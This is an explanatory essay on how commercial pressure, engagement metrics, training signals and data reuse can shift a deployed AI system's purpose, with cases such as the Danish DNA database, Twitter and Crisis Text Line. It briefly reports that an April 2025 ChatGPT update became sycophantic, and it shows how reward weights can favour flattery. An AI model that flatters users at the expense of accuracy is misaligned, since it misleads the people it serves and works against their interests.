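# How a deployed AI system's purpose drifts under commercial pressure

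## What a deployed AI system is for, and how its maker measures success

A company that releases an AI system usually says what the system is for, such as answering questions, keeping someone company or helping with homework. After release, the company keeps retraining the model, adding features and finding uses for what people type. Over months or years, these changes can leave the system mainly serving another purpose, such as bringing people back every day or choosing which advertisements they see. Purpose drift is a growing gap, after release, between what the maker says a system is for and what the maker's decisions favour.

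A small example is the pair of thumb icons that users click to rate answers in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant. OpenAI considers these ratings when it compares candidate versions of a model. In April 2025 it also used them in training, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to make the kinds of answers people had liked more likely. The icons looked the same, but each click now also slightly influenced how the model would answer everyone. Whether that amounts to a new purpose is arguable, since a person who clicks thumbs-down presumably wants the company to learn from it.

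### Stated and effective purpose

A system's stated purpose is what its maker tells users, regulators or customers it is for. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI was unusually direct in saying that the product should help people make progress, learn something or solve a problem, and then get back to their lives. The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked.

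A deployed system's effective purpose is the result that its training, launch decisions and product changes favour, whatever the maker says and whether or not anyone chose it. For example, a team might make twenty changes a year to a homework assistant and keep each one that raises the number of pupils returning the next day. If pupils return because they are learning, the stated and effective purposes coincide. But the team will also keep a change that raises returns and lowers learning. After a few years of such decisions, the assistant will be good at bringing pupils back the next day, even if everyone on the team still believes its purpose is to help with homework.

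The best evidence of a system's effective purpose comes from conflicts in which its maker had to choose between the stated aim and some other result. Outsiders rarely see these conflicts and more often see the targets that managers set for staff, which are weaker evidence. In the same August 2025 post, OpenAI said that it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, citing the greatest competitive pressure the company had seen. He wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo of goals that included raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year. Four employees described the message to New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), whose report was also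 published as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The passage appears in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

That target shows that staff were now expected to increase return visits, which the August post had presented only as something to watch. It does not prove that ChatGPT got worse at helping people, since by OpenAI's own reasoning more return visits could mean more help.

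### How a chat assistant is made and updated

Developers first pretrain a neural network on an enormous amount of text, so that it learns to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue a document but is not yet much of an assistant. OpenAI then fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, some written by people and some by other models.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt. Each response receives several scores, called reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI says it wants these signals to capture whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

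The weights given to training signals matter as much as the choice of signals. Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a shaky business plan, and training uses only two signals, accuracy and user approval, each scored from 0 to 1. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.66. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, so training now favors flattery even though the signals are the same.

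In 2025, OpenAI described how it evaluates a finished candidate model. Staff run the model on sets of test questions, experienced employees talk to it and judge how it feels, and safety tests check for serious harms and can block a launch. If the candidate looks promising, the company runs an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what they do. OpenAI looks at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers they prefer when shown them side by side, and how they use the product. People then decide whether to release the model. This cycle repeats often. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year.

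Random assignment makes an A/B test powerful. If 40 percent of people with the old version return the following week and 41 percent of people with the new one do, the gap could easily be luck with 1,000 people in each group, but with 100,000 in each it is more than four times the standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) and almost certainly real. A service with hundreds of millions of users can therefore detect very slight effects on whatever it counts, though it learns nothing from the test about effects it doesn't count.

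An A/B test also shapes the product without changing the training scores. A company could keep return visits out of its reward signals and still end up with a model that encourages them, by releasing whichever version brought the most people back.

### Counting use

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by visits, messages or time. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month.

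An assistant has 1,000 weekly active users if 1,000 different people used it at least once in a week. If 300 of them use it on an average day, it has 300 daily active users, and the average user turns up on about two days a week (300 × 7 / 1,000). Retention is the share of a particular group of users who are still using the assistant after a given time. If 200 people signed up in the first week of March and 80 of them used it again four weeks later, four-week retention was 40 percent.

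Now suppose the company sets a goal of 5 percent more daily users, which would raise the daily average from 300 to 315 and the weekly total from 2,100 visits to 2,205. The extra 105 visits could come from 50 new people with the same habits as everyone else, or from 105 existing users who each open the app on one more day a week. Either would meet the target, though winning new customers is quite different from making existing ones come more often.

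OpenAI's usage figures are similarly ambiguous. The company counts people as active if they have sent a message in the past seven days. It reported in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that adults sent 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. The wider range of tasks suggests growing usefulness, because habit alone would not obviously lead people to new kinds of task. But a message count alone is compatible with either usefulness or habit, and five messages may be a rich exchange or four failed attempts at an answer.

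Kristina Lerman, a computer scientist at Indiana University, defines functional misalignment in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) as a systematic mismatch between the observable behaviour an algorithm predicts and the human goals the predictions are supposed to serve. Lerman argues that quick, emotional reactions are frequent and easy to predict, while considered judgments are neither, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from the reactions. What the system shows people then shapes their next reactions, which become new training data.

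Lerman writes mainly about social media feeds and offers a framework rather than a new experiment, but the paper draws on an older experiment called MusicLab. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often earlier participants had downloaded them. Songs that got an early lead drew further downloads, and a song's quality, which the researchers measured in a separate control condition, was a poor guide to its popularity. The parallel with a chat assistant is loose, since an assistant has no chart of hit songs, but there too a count of user behaviour can be accurate and still be a bad measure of what people hoped it stood for.

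### Who pays, and for what

A subscription earns the same fee whether a customer sends ten messages a month or a thousand, and the thousand cost more to serve. The seller should therefore be happy with customers who get what they need quickly and log off, as long as they renew. OpenAI makes roughly this case, arguing that if ChatGPT helps people, they will subscribe for the long term. The argument is good but incomplete, because people also renew out of habit or attachment, and those renewals look the same in the company's accounts.

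Advertising gives an assistant's maker reason to want frequent use and to know what users are about to do. Each further conversation is another place for an advertisement, and a conversation in which someone is choosing a mattress is worth more to an advertiser than one about Roman history. OpenAI puts this more favourably, saying that relevant options have real value to people close to a decision if they are clearly labelled and useful. ChatGPT has carried advertisements since early 2026, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) presents them as one pillar of the business that helps support the free tier.

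Investors pay now for what they expect a company to earn later. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) note in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that investors tend to value growth over profit at an early stage, on the theory that a company that has captured a market will find a way to make money from it. Uber, for example, ran up a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. Investors with such expectations reward growth in whatever figure they are watching, and that figure can change.

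In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" measure of success would now be time-discounted revenue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*. Time-discounted revenue is expected future revenue converted to its value today. At a discount rate of 20 percent a year, $100 due in two years counts as about $69. Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that needs a second step to turn into revenue. He asked staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it and to plan mostly around a six-month horizon.

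The new measure makes it harder to defend a change that helps users but earns nothing within the year. It does not necessarily increase the pressure for engagement, since a team that no longer has to maximise user numbers might stop chasing idle visits. *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the memo, reports that Brockman also wrote that the company should resist pressures that get in the way of its mission. As recently as September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had defended delaying the stock market listing by arguing that the company must be able to make decisions not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Yildirim, *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, 2026). How much these assurances matter will depend on what the company gives up to honour them.

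These pressures are strongest for a free product that is expensive to run. An ordinary website spends almost nothing to serve one more reader, but a chat assistant uses computing power for every answer. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent around $4 billion serving free users in 2025, between 40 and 50 percent of what it spent on running its models. That is less than five dollars for each of the roughly 900 million people who used ChatGPT weekly at the end of that year, but a free user brings in none of it, and each new one adds to the cost. By December 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million paid.

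Growth in free users by itself increases OpenAI's losses, though free users are not the main cause of them. The company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion (Fortune, 2026). Research and development alone cost $19.18 billion, according to the accounts Zitron published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The company can ration free use, turn free users into subscribers, show them advertisements or persuade investors to keep waiting. Advertising is tempting because Sevilla and colleagues thought it could bring in between $2 billion and $15 billion a year without any growth in users, which is between half and several times the cost of the free service.

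### Three routes to a new purpose

A deployed AI system's purpose can change when its maker changes the reward signals used in training, the weight given to each, or the tests that decide which candidate model to release. These changes alter how the model itself behaves.

A system's purpose can also change through what the product encourages, without any change to the model. Notifications, remembered details, a default voice and suggested next questions all affect how long people stay and how soon they return. Product features can also support the stated purpose. In August 2025, OpenAI added reminders that suggest a break during long sessions, which appear to serve that purpose while somewhat reducing the time people spend using the product.

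A system's purpose can also drift when its maker changes how it uses the conversations and ratings it collects. An assistant can give exactly the same answers as last year while its maker starts using the questions to pick advertisements. Users may have no way to notice, because nothing on the screen needs to change.

The routes can affect one another. The thumb ratings began as data about an answer and were later used in training. It is still useful to distinguish the routes, because a safeguard on one may do nothing about the others. For example, a rule that bars advertisers from influencing a model's training does not limit the company's notifications or restrict who may analyse the conversations.

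### When a boundary counts as having held

A boundary is any promise, procedure, legal duty, ownership structure or technical design meant to keep a system or its data to a given purpose. It held if it stopped a use that someone wanted, and failed if the use went ahead. It was repaired if the maker reversed the use after exposure. Repair is better than failure, but it comes only after the use has reached people and someone has discovered it. A boundary is untested if no one is known to have tried to cross it.

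An untested promise should not count as a success just because nothing has gone wrong. Suppose a company has made ten promises, of which two held under pressure, two gave way and six have never been tested. Counting the six as successes gives a record of eight out of ten, but the record among tested promises is two out of four. The six may turn out to be excellent, but they provide no evidence yet, because a promise such as not selling something is easiest to keep before there is a buyer.

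OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. But OpenAI later acknowledged that none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked it. In April 2025, the company released an update that broke the rule, then withdrew the update within days. Anyone who had taken the written rule as evidence that users were protected would have been wrong.

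The public record also underreports boundaries that hold. When a manager proposes a new use of customer data and a colleague stops it in a meeting, the boundary has held, but usually nobody outside the company hears of it. Failures are more likely to reach a newspaper or a court. "Untested" therefore means that no test is publicly known, and some boundaries with that label have probably held in private.

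## Function creep: when a new use becomes a change of purpose

Most new uses of a system don't change its purpose. A hospital that starts sending reminders from its appointment records is still using them to manage appointments. If it used the same records to tell employers which of their staff had been ill, nearly everyone would agree that the purpose had changed. Many real cases lie between these two, and critics who think a new use has gone too far usually call it function creep.

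Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", but nobody had written a paper about what it means until Koops (2021). *The concept of function creep* defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

### The parts of Koops's definition

A system's proper activity is what it ought to do, which is usually much less than what it can do. A phone company's computers could work out where each customer slept last night, but their proper activity is connecting calls and billing for them. What counts as proper is a judgment that may rest on what the maker promised, what the law allows or what users reasonably expected, and these sometimes conflict.

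A transformative change is a change in kind. A phone company that doubles its number of customers is doing the same thing on a larger scale, but if it starts selling their location data to shops, it has taken up a new activity, even if it sells very little data.

"Imperceptibly" is the hardest word to define. Koops observes that "creep" can suggest slowness, invisibility, stealth or uncanniness, but these don't always occur together. A company can change a system slowly in full view, or overnight in secret. The engineers who build a new function know about it, so it makes most sense to ask whether the people entitled to object, such as users, regulators or the organisation's own board, could see both that something had changed and how much it mattered.

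A contestable change is one that people could reasonably dispute, even if it isn't wrong. Koops uses contestability to distinguish function creep from innovation. Function creep causes concern partly because of the change itself and partly because nobody has properly acknowledged it as a transformation that needs discussion. People who call a change function creep are therefore demanding a debate that should already have happened. The term can apply to a beneficial change that was never debated, but not to a terrible one that a government announces, debates and adopts, even if there are other good reasons to oppose it.

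### How small steps hide a change in kind

Koops argues that the term "function creep" reveals change that only looks linear. Each step seems to add about as much as the one before, but at some point the system becomes a different kind of thing.

*Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) reconstructs a good example, the Danish police DNA database. The database opened in 2000 for investigating a short list of serious crimes, such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. Burglary had not come up in six years of political debate, and the law did not let the police register burglars. But that autumn the police on the island of Bornholm, who had a burglary problem, spotted a loophole that let them store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new laboratory technique could extract a profile from the saliva on cigarette butts and soft-drink bottles, which burglars tended to leave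 behind.

The Bornholm police collected cigarette butts and bottles and had the national police store the DNA profiles. When they charged someone with burglary, they took a blood sample and compared its profile with the database but did not add it. In early 2001 this caught a burglar whom they eventually charged with 44 counts of burglary and theft. Other districts copied the method, and the Copenhagen police used it against cannabis dealers. By 2004 the database held more unidentified profiles from burglaries than all its other profiles combined. The following year, parliament let the police register burglars, dealers and most other people charged with crimes that carry prison sentences. By 2017 the database covered more than 110,000 people.

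A tool for a few hundred suspects in grave cases had become a routine part of police work. By the time parliament voted to approve this wider use, it was already established and successful. No single step seems scandalous, because the police used a power they had and solved real crimes.

Small steps can add up to a change of purpose because people compare each proposal with the latest arrangement instead of the original one. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) traces this pattern in Swedish surveillance law. In the 1970s, Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom it could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. Two official inquiries in the late 1980s refused to go further, and one of them called more exceptions "out of the question". When the government went further in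 2007, it cited the 1970s exception as proof that the new powers were not unprecedented.

This resembles a slippery slope argument, but the two claims differ. In a slippery slope argument, as LaFollette describes it in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, an apparently acceptable action is probably immoral because it will probably lead, through a series of small, similar steps, to immoral circumstances. This is a forecast, and it counts against taking the first step. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh describes the awkward choice facing someone who quite likes a measure but fears that it will lead others to support a much worse one. They can oppose the good measure, or take its benefits and trust that the bad one will never come.

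An accusation of function creep concerns a change that has already happened or is under way. The critic has to show only that the steps add up to a change in kind that nobody decided on as such, not that the first step caused the last. The remedy is also milder. Denmark could have kept its database, and even let the Bornholm police try their idea, while requiring a debate before a tool for murder cases became one for burglary cases.

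### Neighbouring ideas

The main problem with feature creep is clutter. A note-taking app that adds a calendar, a chat window and a drawing tool may become slow and confusing, but its purpose is still taking notes.

Mission creep happens to organisations and operations, whether or not they involve data. American troops went to Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries, and by the following summer the United Nations operation that took over from them was trying to capture a warlord.

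In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement, in which officials adopt a rule because it serves some aim and in time follow it for its own sake. His example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian-born pilot on Richard Byrd's Antarctic expedition. US officials refused Balchen citizenship because the voyage had interrupted the required five years of continuous residence, even though he was on a ship flying the American flag. A product team displaces its goal in much the same way when it comes to pursue daily visits for their own sake, even if it adds no new function to the product.

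Outsiders can misuse a system without its maker changing what it is for, as when a fraudster uses a chat assistant to write phishing emails. Whether the purpose has changed is less clear if the maker knows about the fraudsters and keeps them as paying customers.

Ordinary innovation can transform a system as much as function creep can. For example, the US military developed the satellite navigation system GPS for its own use, and in 1983 President Reagan publicly announced that civilian aircraft would be able to use it too.

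Another kind of change fits none of these labels well. A system can keep its official purpose and add no functions while the balance between its existing functions shifts. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, studies this in software that American states and counties use to run welfare programmes. Welfare agencies have always both helped claimants and policed them, and the same software can do either. Dedyaev judges the current balance by who bears the burden of a false alarm. The system leans towards support if the state does and towards control if the claimant does.

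Dedyaev argues that the drift tends to run towards control, because an agency can count the money it saved and the violations it caught within a budget year, while the crises it prevented are hard to count. Reversing the drift is much harder than starting it. Michigan switched on its unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, with a single administrative decision. The system falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and undoing this took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Dedyaev chose six cases to trace how the drift happens, so they cannot show how common it is.

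Dedyaev presents this shift in balance as something function creep leaves out, since people normally use that term for a system that expands. Koops's definition is broader because it requires only a change, and a large enough shift in balance could count as one. Purpose drift covers both expansion and shifts in balance. For a chat assistant, the shift in balance may be the more important of the two, because return visits, like money saved, are easy to count, while problems that users solved and forgot about, like crises averted, are hard to count.

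### If every system is built for reuse

Arif Kornweitz, who studies AI ethics in humanitarian work, thinks it is misleading to talk about function creep. The essay *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, published by the AI Now Institute, argues that engineers build algorithmic systems so that people can repurpose them. A model that recognises tents in satellite images can estimate the population of a refugee camp or help an army find one. If such systems are attractive mainly because they are flexible, function creep is how they operate. Calling it an exception suggests that somebody is normally in control. Whoever can define the "correct" use also decides which changes get noticed as deviations.

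Wisman (2013), in *Purpose and Function Creep by Design*, raises a similar worry about European Union policy on the Internet of Things, the network of household and other objects that send and receive data. Wisman asks whether a policy of connecting everything first and finding uses later amounts to creep by design. Such a system may never have had a narrow purpose to depart from.

Kornweitz is right about how systems work, but the conclusion does not follow. A system's ability to do many things does not determine which of them its maker may use it for. A locksmith's tools can open any door, but we still distinguish a locksmith from a burglar. It also matters little that repurposing is common, since speed limits still apply even though drivers constantly break them. "Proper" refers to what is permitted, so a system with many possible uses can still have a definite proper activity, as long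 as someone has committed to one.

Bøge and Lauritsen stress that function creep takes work and can stall, so the Danish history also counts against treating it as a natural tendency of technology. European governments agreed to link their police DNA databases by August 2011. But some countries had no database, some could not get a parliamentary majority, the laboratories had recorded different parts of the genome, and much of the software was home-made and incompatible. Five years after the deadline, the network was still only partly working. If identifiable people have to push a new use through, other people can ask them to justify it or stop them.

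Kornweitz's point about power is stronger. If the maker alone defines the proper activity, it can define it so broadly that nothing counts as a change, or rewrite the definition later. A company that says it collects data "to run and develop the business" has ruled out almost nothing. So for the proper activity to be a useful test of function creep, it has to depend partly on something outside the maker's control, such as what the maker told people when they handed over their data, or what the law lets it do.

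One of Kornweitz's cases falls outside Koops's definition. The World Food Programme, a UN agency, keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. When it announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to US intelligence, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were passing information to the Americans. The agency said Palantir had no access to SCOPE, so the system's activity had not changed, but the possibility of a new use had still put people in danger. Kornweitz takes this as a reason to widen the idea of function creep. It seems better to treat function creep and a plausible fear of it as two separate ways a data system can harm people.

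### Fixing the purpose in law

European law tries to settle the question by making organisations commit to a purpose in advance. Under Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an organisation may collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process the data in a way incompatible with those purposes. This rule, called purpose limitation, allows some new uses, and most of the argument is over what counts as "incompatible".

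Article 6(4) of the GDPR, as the EU adopted it in 2016, gives a test for cases where the organisation has neither the person's consent for the new use nor a specific law that permits it. The organisation must consider, among other things:

- any link between the original purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the data, and especially its relationship with the people concerned;
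- the nature of the data, with particular attention to sensitive kinds such as health data;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

Suppose the maker of a homework assistant wants to analyze pupils' questions to find out which of its algebra explanations confuse them. This use is closely linked to the original purpose, pupils would probably expect it, and the likely result is a better explanation. If the company instead used the questions to choose advertisements for private tutors, the link would be much weaker. The users are children who may be there because a teacher told them to be, and the advertiser would profit from their failures. Replacing names with codes would reduce the risk but wouldn't make the two purposes any more alike. It seems fairly clear that the first use is compatible with the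 original purpose and the second is not. But the article attaches no weights to its factors, which leaves a company's lawyers plenty of room to argue about cases between these two. Kornweitz adds that police and intelligence agencies often have mandates broad enough to get around the principle.

Purpose limitation also does more to protect data than to protect people from a changed product. A developer that launches the more flattering of two candidate models may not have put anyone's data to a new use.

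The EU's AI Act ties an intended purpose to each AI system. Article 3(12), as adopted in 2024, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material are the evidence of that intent, so a provider cannot easily advertise one purpose and put another in the manual. Under Article 25, a company that changes the intended purpose of someone else's system so that it becomes "high-risk", a legal category that includes recruitment and much of education, takes on the provider's legal duties. An employer that buys an ordinary chat assistant and sets it to rank job applicants could take on those duties.

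Providers of high-risk systems have to assess them before sale, monitor them afterwards and reassess them after a "substantial modification". In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) points out that regulators are in effect deciding whether an updated system is still the same system. He imagines a hospital tool that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an epidemic, the provider retrains it nightly for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions, while the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists that nothing essential has changed because accuracy is stable, but many of the doctors disagree.

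Under Ferrario's test, a system counts as the same system only if its function, the requirements for working properly (accuracy, fairness, explainability and so on) and how well it meets them are all unchanged. The imagined hospital tool fails this test unless the provider anticipated the changes in its documents. The test is strict, and nobody has yet tried it as a compliance procedure. It is appealing because it could detect a change that leaves the wording of the official purpose intact.

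Courts may need their own test when public bodies find new uses for data. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* proposes one for city governments that repurpose administrative systems for policing or security. A judge would compare the original legal basis with the new use, then look for explicit authority, limits on access and storage, effects on people's rights, and independent oversight.

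The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, so the wording of these articles in force at the end of 2026 may differ from the original.

A change of purpose is harder to identify in a general-purpose model. A provider can state the purpose of a system that reads chest X-rays in one sentence, and an inspector can check the system against it. OpenAI's stated purpose for ChatGPT is so broad that it covers nearly any subject. A new topic can hardly count as a change of purpose, because helping with a divorce falls within that purpose as much as helping with a tax return does. Article 25 extends to general-purpose systems, but it applies to a company that puts one to a high-risk use. It does not cover a provider whose assistant stays general and gradually comes to favour return visits, because that is not on the list of high-risk uses.

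A general assistant can still have a definite purpose, even though it isn't limited to one subject. Its maker can commit to whose interests the answers serve, which results decide whether a new version launches, and what the maker will not do with the conversations. For example, a promise not to use what people type to choose advertisements is as testable for a general assistant as for one that discusses only tax.

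### Twitter's security numbers

In May 2013, Twitter began offering two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent to the user's phone as well as a password. Twitter said on its help page that the extra step would ensure that only the user could get into the account. Later that year it began requiring a phone number or email address from users whose accounts showed suspicious activity, and in 2015 it began asking for phone numbers in case people forgot their passwords.

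Meanwhile, Twitter was building a tool for advertisers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2022), filed on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Starting in January 2014, advertisers could upload lists of their customers' email addresses, and starting in September 2014, lists of their phone numbers. They could also use lists from data brokers. Twitter matched the lists against its own records and showed the advertisements to the people it found. The complaint alleges that these records included contact details Twitter had collected for security, and that until at least September 2019 it did not adequately tell users it was using them this way. More than 140 million users had provided contact details for security, about 2 million of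 them for two-factor authentication, 37 million for account recovery and 104 million to unlock an account.

Under Koops's definition, the proper activity is easy to identify because Twitter had described it on the screen where it asked for the phone number. The change was transformative because a number that had protected the user now helped a third party reach that user. It was imperceptible because nothing on the screen changed. Twitter could have argued plausibly that advertising paid for the service, bringing in $2.99 billion of its $3.4 billion revenue in 2019, and that an advertiser that uploads a phone number already has it. But people cannot weigh such arguments about a practice they have not heard of, and the complaint's central claim was that users would have wanted to know about it before deciding whether to give a number.

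"Creep" is less apt here than it first appears, though, because the matching tools were already running when nearly everyone affected gave Twitter their details. The 104 million users who unlocked their accounts did so from September 2014, and the 37 million who gave details for account recovery did so from June 2015. Their information had two uses from the start, and Twitter told them about only one. The company's records over time show a security database acquiring a second function, but for users this was concealment, and the government charged Twitter with deception.

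The penalty also depended on deception. According to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022), the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation. It could fine Twitter because the company had settled an earlier case in 2011 by accepting an order not to misrepresent how it protected users' private information. The complaint did cite a rule much closer to purpose limitation, but that rule covered only data from Europe. Twitter had joined Privacy Shield, which let American companies receive European data if they followed certain principles. One of these barred companies from processing that data in ways incompatible with the purpose of collection.

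According to Digital Policy Alert, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, and a court approved the order on 26 May 2022. The payment equalled about 18 days of Twitter's 2019 advertising revenue, for a practice that had lasted more than five years. The FTC also barred Twitter from profiting from the data it had collected deceptively, and required it to notify users and offer forms of two-factor authentication that don't need a phone number. Twitter had therefore failed to keep its promise about security for years before anyone corrected the problem. The 2011 order did not prevent that failure, but it did make it expensive.

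### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteer counsellors exchange text messages with people in distress, some of them suicidal. *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, by the technology scholar danah boyd (2022), a founding member of the charity's board, is the fullest account of how it used those messages.

The charity had to store messages because counsellors hand conversations over to one another and people come back hours or days later. Supervisors read the conversations to help counsellors improve. The charity then used past conversations to train new counsellors, which meant using one person's messages to help another. When too many people texted at once, it analysed their opening messages so that those in most physical danger got a reply first. It published trends it had noticed, and later gave approved researchers controlled access to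 conversations with identifying details removed. Finally, it shared conversations, also with identifying details removed, with Loris.ai, a for-profit company that the charity's founder had set up with the board's permission. The charity held a large stake in the company.

Each of these uses resembled the one before, and the board modelled its agreement with Loris on its agreement with the researchers. But with each new use, the benefit moved further from the person who sent the text, first to the next person in crisis, then to mental health services in general, and then to businesses. The board had expected Loris to train people in handling difficult conversations. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris instead used the data to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in their chats.

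The board took some care and kept some limits in place. Insurers and others wanted the charity's data, but boyd says the board refused every sale. It also rejected plans to give Loris full access to the charity's systems. The board approved Loris partly because the charity needed income beyond donations, and boyd voted for it hoping that teaching more people these skills would mean fewer of them needed a crisis line. The terms of service allowed the data sharing, but boyd never regarded that as consent, knowing that nobody in a crisis reads them.

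Unlike Twitter, the charity had been open about the arrangement. In a post that Truth or Fiction reproduced, it boasted that it was the majority shareholder in Loris. Still, a frightened person texting at night could not have perceived the change, and the charity presented it as a new way of funding good work, without suggesting that the messages now served another purpose. Koops describes this failure, in which people can see a transformation but nobody acknowledges it as one.

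Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* describes how, three days later, after a public outcry and a letter from Brendan Carr of the Federal Communications Commission, the charity ended the sharing and asked Loris to delete the data it had received. The board had frozen the agreement after a change of leadership in 2020, which stopped the flow of new data, but had put off deciding whether to end it. These steps only partly restored the boundary, because deleting transcripts does not by itself remove what a model has learned from them.

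The agreement with Loris was a better place to stop than the earlier decision to train counsellors on old conversations, and boyd, who voted for the agreement, has written that with hindsight it was the wrong vote. Someone making a slippery slope argument at the start could have correctly predicted that the conversations used for training would one day help companies deal with annoyed customers. But acting on that prediction would have meant worse training for counsellors who talk to suicidal people.

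In its defence, the charity cited the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that had once called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied that its praise had concerned sharing data with academic researchers, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022). The charity had applied an endorsement of one use to another, much as it had extended the use of the messages themselves. EPIC (2022) also held that using crisis conversations for commercial research crosses an ethical line, however thoroughly they are anonymised. If that is right, the main issue was who received the messages and on what terms, rather than whether they were anonymous. The recipient and the terms are two of the five features of an information flow that the theory of contextual integrity examines.

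## Contextual integrity: judging a new flow of information

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed starting from the problem of surveillance in public places. A company that films a street can truthfully say that anybody standing there could have seen the same things, yet many people feel it has done something wrong. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that they are right, because information carries norms from the setting in which people revealed it, and this kind of surveillance breaks those norms. Nissenbaum was applying to information the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that each sphere of life has its own rules for distributing goods, so that money may buy a car but not a vote.

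### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

A social context is an area of life, such as health care, education, friendship or politics, with its own roles, activities, norms and purposes. In *Privacy in Context*, a short essay that shares its title with her 2010 book, Nissenbaum shows why purposes matter by imagining a visitor from space who reports everything that doctors and patients do but not what a hospital is for. The audience back home can't make sense of the report. A context is different from a place, because one place can belong to several contexts. Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) point out in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that a teaching hospital belongs to both health care and education.

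Each context has norms about who may tell what to whom. An American personnel officer who asks a job applicant whether she is married has asked something inappropriate, but the same question is perfectly normal on a date. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, holds that a full description of any flow of information has five parameters:

- the subject, or the person the information is about;
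- the sender;
- the recipient;
- the information type, such as a symptom, a salary or a school grade;
- the transmission principle, or the condition under which the information passes, such as confidence, consent, sale or legal compulsion.

An evaluator describes the people involved by their roles, such as doctor or employer, because what someone may properly know depends on the role.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Kumar and colleagues looked for it in interviews with fitness tracker users by picking out remarks that amounted to "this is fine if". One person would give a doctor the data if the doctor needed it for treatment. Another would give it to an insurer only in return for something, such as lower premiums.

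Checking all five parameters can reveal a change that people would otherwise miss. When drivers paid road tolls in cash, the collector saw each car and soon forgot it. An electronic tag sends the vehicle's identity to a central database, which keeps a permanent record that many people can consult. The driver is in public in both cases, but the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle have all changed.

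On this view, a patient who describes a rash to a doctor gives up no privacy, because privacy is not the same as secrecy. Privacy is also more than control over one's own information, since consent is only one transmission principle among many. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argued that asking people to accept a privacy policy cannot replace a norm, because it assumes they can understand everything relevant to the choice when they click.

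### From a changed flow to a verdict

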